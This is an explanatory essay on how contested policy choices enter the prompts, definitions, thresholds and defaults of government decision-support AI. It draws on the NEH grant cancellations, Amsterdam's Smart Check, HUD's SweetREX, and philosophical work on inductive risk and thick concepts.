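# Policy choices hidden in the selection criteria of decision-support AI

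## What a selection criterion is and how policy enters it

A decision-support tool is software that flags, scores or ranks cases for a person who formally makes the decision. Public bodies use such tools when they have more cases than their staff can read: regulations they might repeal, benefit applications they might check, or contracts they might cancel, as the US Department of Veterans Affairs did in 2025. A tool's selection criterion is the rule it uses to pick out cases. The criterion can sit in a written instruction to a language model, in a list of keywords, in a label or in a numerical score. Whoever writes it has to turn a word like "outdated" or "risky" into something software can apply. There are often several reasonable ways to do this, and they lead to different policies.

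One project that such a tool flagged was "How the City Became Plastic", a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. It had a grant from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the US agency that funds work in fields like history and philosophy. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end programmes and grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). In March, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the president's new cost-cutting office, began going through the NEH's grants.

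*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal court ruling on the cancellations, describes what they did. NEH staff had already rated each grant for its connection to DEI and the other subjects in the president's orders. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked "N/A" and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. ChatGPT answered yes for the plastics history, on the grounds that the industry had influenced city officials, and ended its answer with "#DEI". It gave the same label to a project that promised to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses and offer insight into Jewish thought.

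Fox ran 1,162 descriptions through the prompt, according to exhibits published by ACLS, a federation of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs. DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants that April. In May 2026 Judge McMahon held that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument, writing in a passage quoted by the law blog SDNY Blog that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and "defined the operative viewpoint-based criterion".

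### Two kinds of tool

Fox's spreadsheet is a simple example of how a prompted language model is used. Someone writes an instruction, called the prompt, and a script or an employee adds each item beneath it in turn. The model returns a label for each item, usually with a sentence of explanation. The explanation is also generated text, so it can sound sensible without describing how the label was produced. Because the model sees each item alone, the number it will flag isn't fixed. The same prompt might flag five rules in one rulebook and most of the rules in another.

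To build a statistical model, developers choose a target variable, which is the quantity they want to predict, and gather past cases in which they know its value. From these cases they fit a formula that links the target to facts on file, and the formula gives every new case a score. Amsterdam built such a model, called Smart Check, to find welfare applications that needed a closer look. The target was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The model computed a score from 15 facts about the applicant, none of which was explicitly gender or ethnic background, and the city sent applications that scored above 0.56 for further investigation. The city tried the model on live applications in 2023 and then shelved it.

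Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, distinguish five types of government AI. One type involves no learning and consists of rules that a programmer has written into code. Anyone can read such a rule and still miss the policy in it. Their example is a rule that refuses a benefit to people who have been continuously out of work for more than six months, which could exclude women who took maternity leave. Fox had also used hand-written rules before the ChatGPT exercise, when he searched the grant descriptions for words including "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot".

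An auditor would look for a prompted model's selection criterion in the prompt and in how the model interprets it. In a statistical model, the criterion is spread across the target variable, the past cases used for training and the cut-off.

### Five places where someone chooses

A hypothetical state agency licenses people for work such as hairdressing, electrical repair and home care, and has 1,000 rules. Its director wants a shorter rulebook. Staff give the rules to a language model one at a time and ask it to flag those that are "outdated or burdensome", with a reason for each. The flagged rules go on a list for repeal, which staff then review. One rule requires applicants to fax a form, and another requires home-care aides to work 60 hours under supervision before they visit clients alone.

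The agency made a choice by asking this question. It could have asked which rules do least for public safety, or which dangers no rule covers, and each question would have produced a different list. Wording matters even when the task stays the same. In *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, Mushkani (2026) gave one language model 50 short dilemmas about street design and changed only the prompts. The model chose a compromise in 24 percent of the dilemmas with a prompt by a single author, and in about half with prompts from a collection built with community groups. The test is small, and Mushkani offers it as an illustration, but it shows that changing the prompt can change the results when the model and cases stay the same. Mushkani also points out that once a single prompt has become the default, people can mistake its assumptions for properties of the model.

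The definition of the key word also matters. Fox left "DEI" undefined and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. "Burdensome" is at least as hard to define because it is what philosophers call a thick concept, a word that both describes and evaluates. Calling the 60 supervised hours burdensome means that they take time, but also suggests that they take too much. The aide who has to put in the hours and the client who will be alone with the aide may well disagree about whether they do. If the prompt doesn't define the word, how the model applies it depends on whatever associations it picked up in training.

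A tool can also work only on what someone has recorded. A stand-in measure is something recordable used in place of what people actually mean. For the NEH grants, the two DOGE employees used only the short descriptions in a spreadsheet column, although full applications and material from the expert reviews existed. At the licensing agency, the stand-in is the text of each rule. The text includes the hours, fees and forms but not the accidents that supervised practice may have prevented, so the model gets most of the information about a rule's burdens and little about its benefits.

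The threshold is how much of the quality in question a case needs to be flagged. In Smart Check it was 0.56. In a prompt, a word or two often sets it. Fox's prompt used "at all", which is about as low as a threshold can go, and the licensing agency would get a much shorter list if it asked for rules that are "clearly" burdensome. Where the threshold should be set depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, in the agency's case keeping a useless rule or dropping a useful one. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk.

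An agency also chooses what happens after a case is flagged. It sets a default, which is the outcome if nobody objects or evidence is missing, and a procedure for review. In Amsterdam, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry on Smart Check, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, a second investigated, and a third, from another department, made the decision. At the NEH, the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare grants where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but the two DOGE employees refused. Staff at the US housing department reviewed rules under a similar presumption. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), the guide to its rule-cutting tool, describes elimination as "the default case". The licensing agency could end up with different rulebooks from the same model output, depending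 on whether it repeals every flagged rule that no employee defends within 30 days or keeps every flagged rule until an employee makes the case against it.

### How a broad goal becomes something a model can predict

People who build these tools seldom deliberately choose a policy at each of these points. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) followed a data science team at a large American e-commerce and media company for six months to see how it arrived at its target variables. One of them worked on the team, and they drew on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes.

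The project they describe belonged to a subsidiary that collects details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have poor credit scores or little credit history. It sells these details, called leads, to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. Nobody had a settled idea of what quality meant. Some thought of the buyer's salary, others of whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance. Since dealers have different standards, the task became matching each buyer with the dealer most likely to approve the loan.

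That called for records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. So the team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in approvals. The company had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed by supplier, such as 476 to 525 from one and 451 to 500 from another. The business analysts then offered a rule of thumb from the trade, that a score above 500 greatly improves a buyer's chances. The team now needed only two groups, and it redefined "quality" as a credit score above 500. Even this was too hard to predict, and for buyers with scores near 500 the models did at best slightly better than a coin flip. Free outside data did not help, the team decided against paying for more, and the company halted the project.

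Each of these steps was sensible, and together they changed who stood to gain. Under the matching version, nearly every buyer has some chance of reaching a dealer, but the matches reproduce the dealers' old preferences, including their prejudices. The cut-off at 500 excludes everyone below it, even buyers some dealer would have taken, but it might lead dealers to consider buyers they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas do not find it obvious which version is fairer, and they report that the team never explicitly debated the question. The choice depended far more on the available data, the cost of getting more and the demands of the business than on anyone's ethical views.

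This was one abandoned project in one company, but interviews in other fields point the same way. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues asked 15 data scientists in education and health care how they had constructed their target variables. The data scientists mostly worked with the data they already had, and would swap one target for another if, say, the first proved hard to predict. They cared about validity, meaning whether the target captures what it should, but weighed it against simplicity, predictability and the resources a project would need.

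Neither study covered prompted language models, which need no past cases and can be set up in an afternoon. With these models, the need for past cases no longer influences the choice of criterion. Convenience probably still does, as it did at the NEH, where a spreadsheet column was ready to use.

### When a stance is contested, and when it is hidden

A policy stance is a position on what people should do or value. It is contested when informed people dispute it, and a practical test is whether they would still disagree if everyone had the same facts. At the licensing agency, nobody is likely to defend the fax rule after learning that the office has no fax machine. But two people could know exactly how many accidents the supervised hours prevent and still disagree about whether low-paid aides should bear the cost.

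A stance is hidden when it shapes the output but nobody has presented it as a choice to the people who use the tool or live with its results. This requires no bad intent. The car-loan team had no view about fair lending to conceal, because it had not discussed one. Publishing the prompt does not always reveal the stance, since a reader may be unable to tell from the word "burdensome" that the agency counts costs to licence holders and leaves out their clients. A stance can also be plain to one person and hidden from another. Fox knew the prompt, but McDonald, whose name was on the cancellation letters, did not know that ChatGPT had produced any of the rationales. One version of the letter told grantees that their work no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and gave no criterion.

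Some bad flags don't reflect a policy stance. The label on the plastics history looks like a plain factual error, since few people on either side of the DEI debate would say that DEI covers lobbying about building codes. Fox also put a grant for digitising African-American newspapers from mid-century California through ChatGPT, which labelled it DEI because the project would preserve "underrepresented voices". McDonald did not think that this was DEI. Someone with a broader definition could say that it was, and no further fact about the newspapers would settle the matter. Until "DEI" has a written definition, an auditor will often be unable to tell whether a flag is an error to correct or a dispute over the definition that somebody with authority must decide.

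A biased dataset is a different problem. People may agree on what they want to know, but the records misstate it more for some groups than for others. Passi and Barocas give the example of arrests, which are a racially biased record of who commits crime. A model trained on arrests will repeat the bias, and testing it against more arrest data will not reveal the problem. Amsterdam trained Smart Check on its own past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility that caseworkers had wrongly marked non-Dutch applicants as suspect more often than Dutch ones. The remedy is better data, but continuing to use data known to be biased would be a policy choice.

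A policy can also be both contested and open. Amsterdam had to choose among conflicting measures of fairness. It decided that the burden of wrongful investigation should fall evenly across groups, and explained that such investigations harm people. Anyone who preferred another measure knew what to object to. Anyone could also read and challenge the president's order on DEI, which directed agencies to identify grantees with funding to "provide or advance" DEI. But Fox greatly widened that policy in the wording of a prompt, from "advance" to "relate at all". A critical history of diversity programmes, for example, relates to DEI without advancing it.

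## Getting the criteria in writing

Fox's broader version of the president's order appeared only in the prompt, which became public because grantees sued. People who commission or audit a tool can avoid needing a lawsuit by asking early for the documents that contain its criteria. A description of the tool's purpose is not enough, because many different criteria would fit it.

### What to ask for

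The most useful document is the complete prompt, exactly as someone ran it, with the name and version of the model. Earlier versions are also useful, with dates and the reason for each change. The records HUD has released on SweetREX, its rule-cutting tool, show how a small difference in wording can matter. DOGE's slides about the tool and the guide for HUD's reviewers list nearly the same nine criteria for eliminating a rule. But one criterion in the guide covers a rule that "is based on" an unlawful handover of Congress's power, while the slides' version covers a rule that "appears based on" one. The slides' wording would probably lead a model to flag more rules. HUD has not released the prompt, so outsiders can't tell which wording the model received, if either.

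A keyword list is short, so a reader can often see at a glance where it will go wrong, as with "melting pot" in Fox's list. An auditor should also find out what happens to a grant that matches, since sending it to a human reader is very different from cancelling it.

For a statistical model, the written criteria should include how the developers defined the label, along with any instructions that told caseworkers when to mark an old case as, say, fraudulent. A model that "predicts fraud" could have learned from court convictions or from caseworkers' suspicions, and these would pick out different people. The threshold should come with the share of cases it flags and the other values the developers considered, because a threshold of 0.56, for example, means little by itself.

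General descriptions of these tools usually mention that a human decides, so an auditor also needs the instructions given to reviewers, which should include the default. DOGE assured HUD staff in its slides, "You are in full control of which regulations stay or go". An auditor would learn only from the reviewers' guide that a rule was slated for removal if nobody had time to defend it.

The slides used to promote the tool are worth requesting because they show what its promoters count as success. In its slides, DOGE promised that each agency could "easily meet the 10:1 cut ratio", a reference to the president's demand that agencies repeal ten rules for every new one. None of the nine criteria mentions a quota, but a team with one to fill has a reason to prefer a prompt that flags many rules.

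Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* lists eleven questions that the advocacy group Governing for Impact put to a US agency about one of its proposed rules. They cover the prompts, the outputs, what staff did with the outputs, and whether anyone outside the agency built or used the AI tool. An auditor using the list would need to add questions about definitions, thresholds and defaults.

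### How criteria have become public

In *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*, the nonprofit legal organisation Democracy Forward reports sending dozens of freedom-of-information requests to more than fifteen US agencies for inputs, parameters, test results and outputs. It says it is still waiting for a meaningful response to most of them. It sued HUD and the State Department after requests dating back to March 2025 went unanswered. HUD is also one of four agencies in a second suit, *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), which the government was still contesting in January 2026.

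The requests to HUD produced the reviewer guide and the nine criteria, but HUD withheld related material. On a slide about "8k+ Words of Prompt Engineering", it left the criteria visible and withheld other content. On the next slide, it withheld everything beneath the heading "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance". For both slides it cited Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects, among other things, officials' discussions before a decision. So the public knows what counted against a rule but not how strong the case against it had to be. The guide calls text marked for deletion "Non Compliant", so a high threshold for compliance may have made rules easier to flag, but this is a guess based on the slide's heading.

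The records a requester receives can depend on luck. When Scott Langmack, a DOGE member at HUD, emailed colleagues the tool's spreadsheets in May 2025, he attached the instructions for reviewers. HUD withheld the text of the email (Langmack, 2025) but released the attachment in full.

HUD later became more restrictive. WIRED reported in July 2026 that HUD had withheld more than 100 documents that Democracy Forward had requested about HUD's use of AI, giving reasons such as "draft of AI prompt" and "deliberative AI input". But the list of withheld files includes "RegulatoryAnalysisPrompt.pdf", identified as Langmack's, so the next requester can ask for it by name.

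Court discovery can go further than a records request because lawyers can read a prompt and also question the people who wrote it, as they did in the humanities grants case. But it requires someone with grounds to sue, and it usually comes after the damage is done. The ruling in that case came 13 months after the grants were cancelled.

It is much quicker if the person who wrote the tool publishes the criteria. Sahil Lavingia, who programmed the veterans' contracts tool, posted his code online, including the prompts, and ProPublica reports that he acknowledged flaws in the code. But this depends on one person being willing to publish. When Democracy Forward sued HUD, Veterans Affairs had not disclosed how it prompted the tools it was using to find guidance documents to repeal.

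Ascher suggests another route for rules in particular. US agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule, and anyone can use a comment to ask whether AI helped write it, which costs far less than a lawsuit. US courts already require an agency that relies on a computer model to explain the model's assumptions and methodology. Ascher concedes that this requirement may not cover every use of AI, but thinks agencies would probably owe a reasoned reply to a comment that makes the legal case for disclosure.

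### What registers and laws require

Public registers should make much of this effort unnecessary, but they mostly list a tool's purpose and the data it uses and leave out the criterion.

US agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 edition lists about 3,600, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. OMB, the White House budget office, decides what agencies must report, and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field. Agencies describe the problem the tool should solve, its expected benefits, its outputs and its data, and they tick any demographic variables the model uses. They link to the code if it is open source, but the inventory has no field for a prompt, a definition or a threshold.

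An agency can fill in such a form properly and reveal very little. A division of the US health department reported two tools that look for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on DEI. FedScoop reports that the division's stated reason for using them was "increased efficiency of review, with reduced administrative burden on staff". A reader would still not know whether a grant has to advance DEI to be flagged or only mention it.

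Agencies must report more about uses they class as "high-impact", including whether they tested the tool and whether people can appeal. A use counts as high-impact only if the AI is the "principal basis" for a decision. This test is awkward for decision-support tools because they are designed to leave the formal decision to a person. According to Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they were not, and many gave the reason that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

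Some tools are missing from the inventory. SweetREX was not in HUD's in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD*, though it is unclear whether HUD ever deployed it. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reports that HUD planned to start using AI at the end of September 2026 to look for waste, fraud and abuse in every payment its grantees make, and had already tried the tool on ten grantees. A week before the launch date, the inventory had no matching entry, and none of the dozens of housing organisations and think tanks that FedScoop contacted had heard of the tool. An agency source said HUD was updating the list. OMB tells agencies to include tools in development and pilots but only encourages them to update their public lists during the year, so a tool that starts in January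 can run for months before the agency has to list it.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is mandatory for central government departments, comes closer to getting the criteria in writing. Departments publish a record of how a tool works, its inputs and outputs, how staff use the output and how people can appeal. Much of the record is free text, so a department can set out its definitions and cut-offs or give only a general account.

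The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to enter each system's purpose and a "basic and concise description" of its data and operating logic in a database. The logic of a system is close to its criterion, but such a short description could easily omit the threshold. Entries on policing and migration go into a part of the database that the public can't see. People affected by certain decisions can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits, but not choosing which rules to repeal or which contracts to cancel. A keyword list written entirely by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so for now an auditor can't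 rely on them.

### What a published assessment can leave out

Canada requires federal bodies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a risk score and an impact level from I to IV. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment for a system that sorts temporary visa applications from abroad into tiers by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers make all refusals and the final decision on every application.

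The assessment has 65 questions about risk, and only nine ask for a written explanation. The immigration department reported that the algorithm was not difficult to interpret or explain. But Das and colleagues found little detail on which facts about an applicant the system uses, what makes an application complex, or how the sorting affects what happens next. The department also reported bias tests, audit trails and change logs, and repeatedly noted that the public could not see them.

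A peer review by Canada's National Research Council adds that the model is a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions about each case. The reviewers praised its transparency, and the department turned down more complex models partly because they would be harder to explain. A decision tree can often be printed and read like a flow chart, but the government published the type of model without its questions.

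The department keeps the sorting rules even from its visa officers, so that the system's assessment of a case won't influence theirs. That is a sensible reason to hide a criterion from reviewers, but it doesn't apply to auditors or the public.

Das and colleagues also collected about 3,200 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada, where people try to work out the criteria from one another's results. One person asked about a friend who had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover and was refused a visa for insufficient funds. Others wondered whether a US visa would speed up the process. This part of the study is weaker evidence about the sorting system, because only about 5 percent of the posts were specifically about these visas and officers made the refusals that puzzled people. Publishing the decision tree would show applicants how the department sorts them,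 but not how much money is enough.

### The criteria statement

None of these schemes requires an agency to put the criterion, its definition and its threshold in one place. A criteria statement does this in about a page. The table shows how the hypothetical licensing agency could write one for "burdensome". "Outdated" is a separate criterion and would need its own statement.

| Field | What it records | Entry for "burdensome" |
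|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The word that picks out cases, and what for | Flag burdensome licensing rules for possible repeal |
| Definition | What the word means here, and what it leaves out | The rule costs applicants a lot of time or money. Benefits to clients do not count at this stage |
| Measure | The recorded facts that the tool uses | Hours and fees in the text of the rule. No accident or complaint records |
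| Threshold | How much is enough | More than 40 hours or $500 |
| Default | What happens if nobody acts or evidence is missing | The rule stays unless an employee makes a written case for repeal. No flag if the text gives no figures |
| Author | Who wrote the criterion, and when | A named policy analyst, 2 February, prompt version 3 |
| Authority | Who approved it, and under what power | The director, 9 February, under a state law that allows the director to propose repeals |
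| Expiry date | When the agency must renew or drop it | 31 December, or the day a new director takes office |

Under this statement, the model should flag the 60 supervised hours for home-care aides. The definition openly leaves clients out, so a client's family could object before the agency runs the tool.

Filling in the form can also reveal that nobody at the agency knows why the threshold is 40 hours, or which law allows the director to do this. It is better to find that out before the model has gone through 1,000 rules.

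A written statement of the criteria records what the agency meant, but a model may apply them loosely. The agency should therefore attach the exact prompt and a sample of both the rules the model flagged and the rules it did not.

### Objections to disclosure

People may game a criterion once they know it. US law accepts this concern in some cases. HUD's disclosure rules, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), protect guidelines for law enforcement investigations if releasing them could help people get around the law. The concern is reasonable for a tool like HUD's payment checker. If it flagged invoices above $10,000, a dishonest grantee could split a large invoice into several small ones. The concern is much weaker for a tool that reads existing regulations, because their text is already written.

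Where gaming is a real risk, an agency can publish the criterion and its definition but show the exact threshold only to auditors and courts. Full secrecy also has drawbacks. Experts told FedScoop they worried that small grantees could not afford to contest the payment checker's errors, and contesting them would be even harder without knowing the criteria. Das and colleagues suggest that hidden criteria may also encourage gaming, as applicants arrange or misstate facts to fit what they think officers want. They did not measure how often this happens.

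Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to publishing a criteria statement than to releasing source code or training methods, which a company may have good reasons to protect, because the statement contains neither. The definition of "burdensome" and the threshold are the agency's decisions, even if a contractor typed them in. The agency can avoid the dispute by writing into the contract that it owns the prompts, label definitions and thresholds and may publish them.

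The need for confidential deliberation is a harder objection to answer. Officials need to try out bad ideas without seeing them in the news, and writing a prompt often takes several attempts. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, told WIRED that "from a technical perspective I think much of it is deliberative". John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the privilege exists so that people can be candid with each other, and that computers "are not entitled to candor". Davisson is right about the chatbot, but an official's draft prompt can still reveal their thinking, as a draft memo would.

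HUD also used this exemption before DOGE existed. Its letter on a *Freedom of Information Act Appeal* shows that in 2022, under President Biden, HUD relied on the exemption to withhold an eight-page plan on access to voting.

A reasonable line would separate drafts from the prompt that the agency actually ran. A prompt that has sorted a thousand rules is no longer just an idea that someone was trying out. US courts have long held that the privilege does not cover an agency's "working law", meaning the rules it applies in practice. An agency could answer that the prompt only produces suggestions and that the decision comes later, and a court might agree. But the agency doesn't have to make that argument. As Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation points out, the privilege is discretionary, so an agency may release a document that the law would let it withhold. HUD (2026) says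 in its annual freedom of information report that its letters to requesters confirm that it has considered whether release would cause foreseeable harm. A requester could ask HUD to name the harm in releasing a prompt that it has already used.

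## Telling technical criteria from policy criteria

Once the criteria are in writing, an auditor can work out who should check each one. A careful editor can find a broken cross-reference, but someone with political authority should decide whether a training rule is too burdensome for low-paid aides. Agencies often put both kinds on one list, where they look alike.

### A test with two reviewers

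The earlier test for a contested stance, whether people would still disagree if they had the same facts, can also separate technical criteria from policy criteria. At the hypothetical licensing agency, two equally skilled reviewers might want different things from government, one far fewer rules for small businesses and the other more protection for clients. If they would still apply a criterion the same way, it is technical. If they would flag different rules, and no further fact would settle the disagreement, the criterion contains a policy choice. The agency can also try this in practice by having two such people mark the same 30 rules separately.

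A broken cross-reference passes the test. If a rule tells applicants to pay the fee set in section 110.8, and section 110.8 no longer exists, both reviewers will flag the reference, whatever they think of fees. HUD gives a similar example in its guide to SweetREX, where a reviewer who deletes a section can ask for the removal of phrases elsewhere that refer to it.

Duplication is mostly a technical criterion. If the same sentence about disinfecting scissors appears in the chapters on hygiene and hairdressing, both reviewers will agree that it is there twice. They could still disagree about whether the repetition does any harm, since a hairdresser who reads only one chapter might miss the rule if the agency kept the other copy. A decision to delete all duplicates therefore involves a small judgment about who needs the repetition.

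"Outdated" can mean several things. A rule can refer to something that no longer exists, like the licensing agency's fax machine, and the two reviewers will agree about that. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, gives a real example in *Adoption of Recommendations* (ACUS, 2023). It asked Congress to remove references to an Interagency Committee on Government Information from a law on government websites, because the committee no longer exists. But it also proposed that the White House budget office update the guidance on agency websites from time to time. Someone who wanted agencies to run their own websites could agree that the committee was gone and still reject that proposal.

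People also call a rule outdated when they think there is now a better way to do the same thing. If the licensing agency inspects salons in person, one reviewer might say that video calls have made the visits obsolete. The other might reply that an inspector can't smell a blocked drain over video. A trial could settle the factual part of this dispute, but the reviewers may also disagree about how many missed problems are acceptable in return for cheaper inspections.

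"Undue burden" fails the test. "Undue" means more than is justified, so anyone applying the phrase must decide how much burden is justified, and the two reviewers would decide differently about the 60 supervised hours for home-care aides.

A precise definition can make a policy criterion pass as a technical one. With the cut-offs in the agency's criteria statement, 40 hours or $500, both reviewers will flag the supervised hours because they only have to compare a number with a cut-off. They still disagree about the definition, which the second reviewer would never have chosen. An auditor should therefore ask whether the two reviewers would apply the definition alike and whether both would have accepted it.

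Reviewers can also disagree because a criterion is vague or the work is hard. Comparing how often they disagree with how often two reviewers who share political aims disagree can help identify these cases. If the rates are similar, the agency probably needs a clearer instruction or better training before a political decision.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Some philosophers would object that no criterion is wholly free of values, so none is purely technical. One argument for this view starts from thick concepts, such as "burdensome". Bernard Williams coined the term "thick concept" in 1985 (Betz 2013, *In defence of the value free ideal*), and his examples included "brutality" and "courage". Whether an act was brutal depends on what happened, but people who call it brutal are also giving a reason not to do it.

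Other philosophers, such as R. M. Hare, thought that such a word could be split into a description and an attitude. "Burdensome" would then mean something like "takes time and money", with disapproval added. This would be convenient for the licensing agency, because the software could work out how much time and money was needed and the director could decide whether to disapprove.

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that some words can't be split into a description and a value judgement, because the description alone won't pick out the right cases. His main example was "cruel", which can't just mean "causing great suffering", because surgeons caused great suffering before there were anaesthetics and most of them weren't cruel. To know where the word applies, a person has to understand what its users object to.

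The same is true of "burdensome". Home-care aides will spend more than 60 hours over a few years washing their hands before every visit, yet hardly anyone would call this requirement burdensome, because the time seems well spent. A list of rules that take more than 40 hours is therefore not a list of burdensome rules. The agency can still use the list, but it should call it "rules that take more than 40 hours". If the spreadsheet column is labeled "burdensome", staff will take the disapproval to be one of the tool's findings.

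This argument gives an auditor good reason to distrust words like "burdensome", "wasteful" and "undue" in a prompt. It is much weaker against the criterion "refers to a section that does not exist". Putnam thought that even plain factual work depends on values, such as a preference for simple and coherent explanations, but the two reviewers share those values, so they are no reason to send a broken cross-reference to the director.

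### How sure is sure enough

The other argument applies to every criterion, because any flag can be wrong. Rudner (1953) set it out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question. Scientists therefore have to make value judgments to do science.

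In Rudner's examples, people want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison, but they can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence. An agency makes the same kind of judgment when it acts on a tool's labels. If it deletes a rule because the tool marked it as a duplicate of another, it has accepted that the two rules mean the same thing and has judged how much certainty that requires.

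The most natural reply is that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that they should give each hypothesis a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. For example, a certain probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but not children. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so there is no single right level of certainty for accepting it. General scientific laws are even harder to set a level for, because people will rely on them in many different decisions, and a mistake will do more harm in some than in others.

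Jeffrey's advice to report probabilities is useful for decision-support tools. Fox made ChatGPT answer yes or no about each humanities grant, which forced a decision on every doubtful case. A tool that reported "60 percent likely to be a duplicate" would at least let the licensing agency decide whether that was enough.

Rudner had already anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 60 percent is to accept the hypothesis that it is 60 percent, so the problem returns. Douglas (2007) developed the point in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argued that someone has to decide whether the estimate is reliable enough to report, and that this decision also depends on what would happen if the estimate were wrong. In her view, probabilities only push the value judgment back a step, where it is harder to see. The same problem arises in software, because a model's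 "60 percent" may not mean that it is right in 60 percent of such cases. Someone has to check the figures against known cases and decide whether they match well enough. Jeffrey still has defenders, including Hatchwell in *Individual values and inductive risk*.

Douglas also shows how early such judgments can arise. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, or none. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. If scientists tend to classify unclear slides as cancer-free, dioxin will seem safer and regulation may be too weak, while the opposite tendency may make regulation needlessly strict. One of the new readings, sponsored by industry, helped to weaken water-quality standards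 in Maine. A policymaker who received only the final cancer rate, even with a margin of error, would not have known how the scientists had chosen to classify unclear slides.

Caseworkers are in a similar position when they decide which old welfare files count as "fraud" and their decisions become a model's training data. The model estimates a probability for each new applicant, but that probability already reflects how the caseworkers classified doubtful files.

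Betz argues that scientific findings should not rest on moral or political values, because a handful of experts would then set goals that elected institutions should set. He accepts most of Rudner's argument but rejects its starting point, that scientists must accept or reject plain claims such as "dioxin causes cancer". Scientists can instead report a range, write that an outcome is possible given what is known, or make the result conditional ("if we accept this rate of error, we find the following"). A claim can be hedged until it is about as certain as the claim that Africa is larger than Australia.

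Betz's main example is the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Its guidance to authors distinguishes six levels of understanding, from poorly known processes to quantities with a full probability distribution, and recommends a different sort of statement for each. Where knowledge is very poor, scientists may just say so. Betz argues that Douglas's argument requires every hedged claim to carry a substantial risk of error, and that this is plainly false. He thinks the remaining doubt about whether experts have correctly described their own ignorance is too small to matter to a policymaker.

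Critics have replied that advisers can't always stop there. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel still has to "translate" its claims. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also finds that advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, including the form in which they must communicate their results.

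The licensing agency would soon run into this difficulty. Nobody will read 1,000 hedged paragraphs, one for each rule, so someone will ask for a list, and a rule is either on the list or not. Betz's method still helps because it lets the person with authority choose the cut-off openly, instead of leaving it to a programmer. But it doesn't help with thick concepts, as Betz acknowledges when he sets that criticism aside. Calling a rule "probably burdensome" still involves a value judgment about what counts as a burden.

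### Why sorting still makes sense

If the argument from inductive risk is right, even the search for broken cross-references involves a value judgment about how many false alarms to tolerate. But hardly anyone would dispute that judgment. A false alarm takes a member of staff a few minutes to check, and the two reviewers would probably accept about the same number. Douglas grants that values sometimes play little or no role, for example where there is almost no uncertainty. Her argument shows that technical criteria also need a sensible tolerance for error, which is a much weaker conclusion than that they are all political.

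The thick-concept argument supports a stronger conclusion, but about fewer criteria. It gives good reason to think nobody can apply "undue burden" neutrally, however much evidence they have. Together, the two arguments imply that technical and policy criteria differ by degree. An auditor can still use the distinction, just as a doctor can treat some patients as urgent without an exact definition of urgency.

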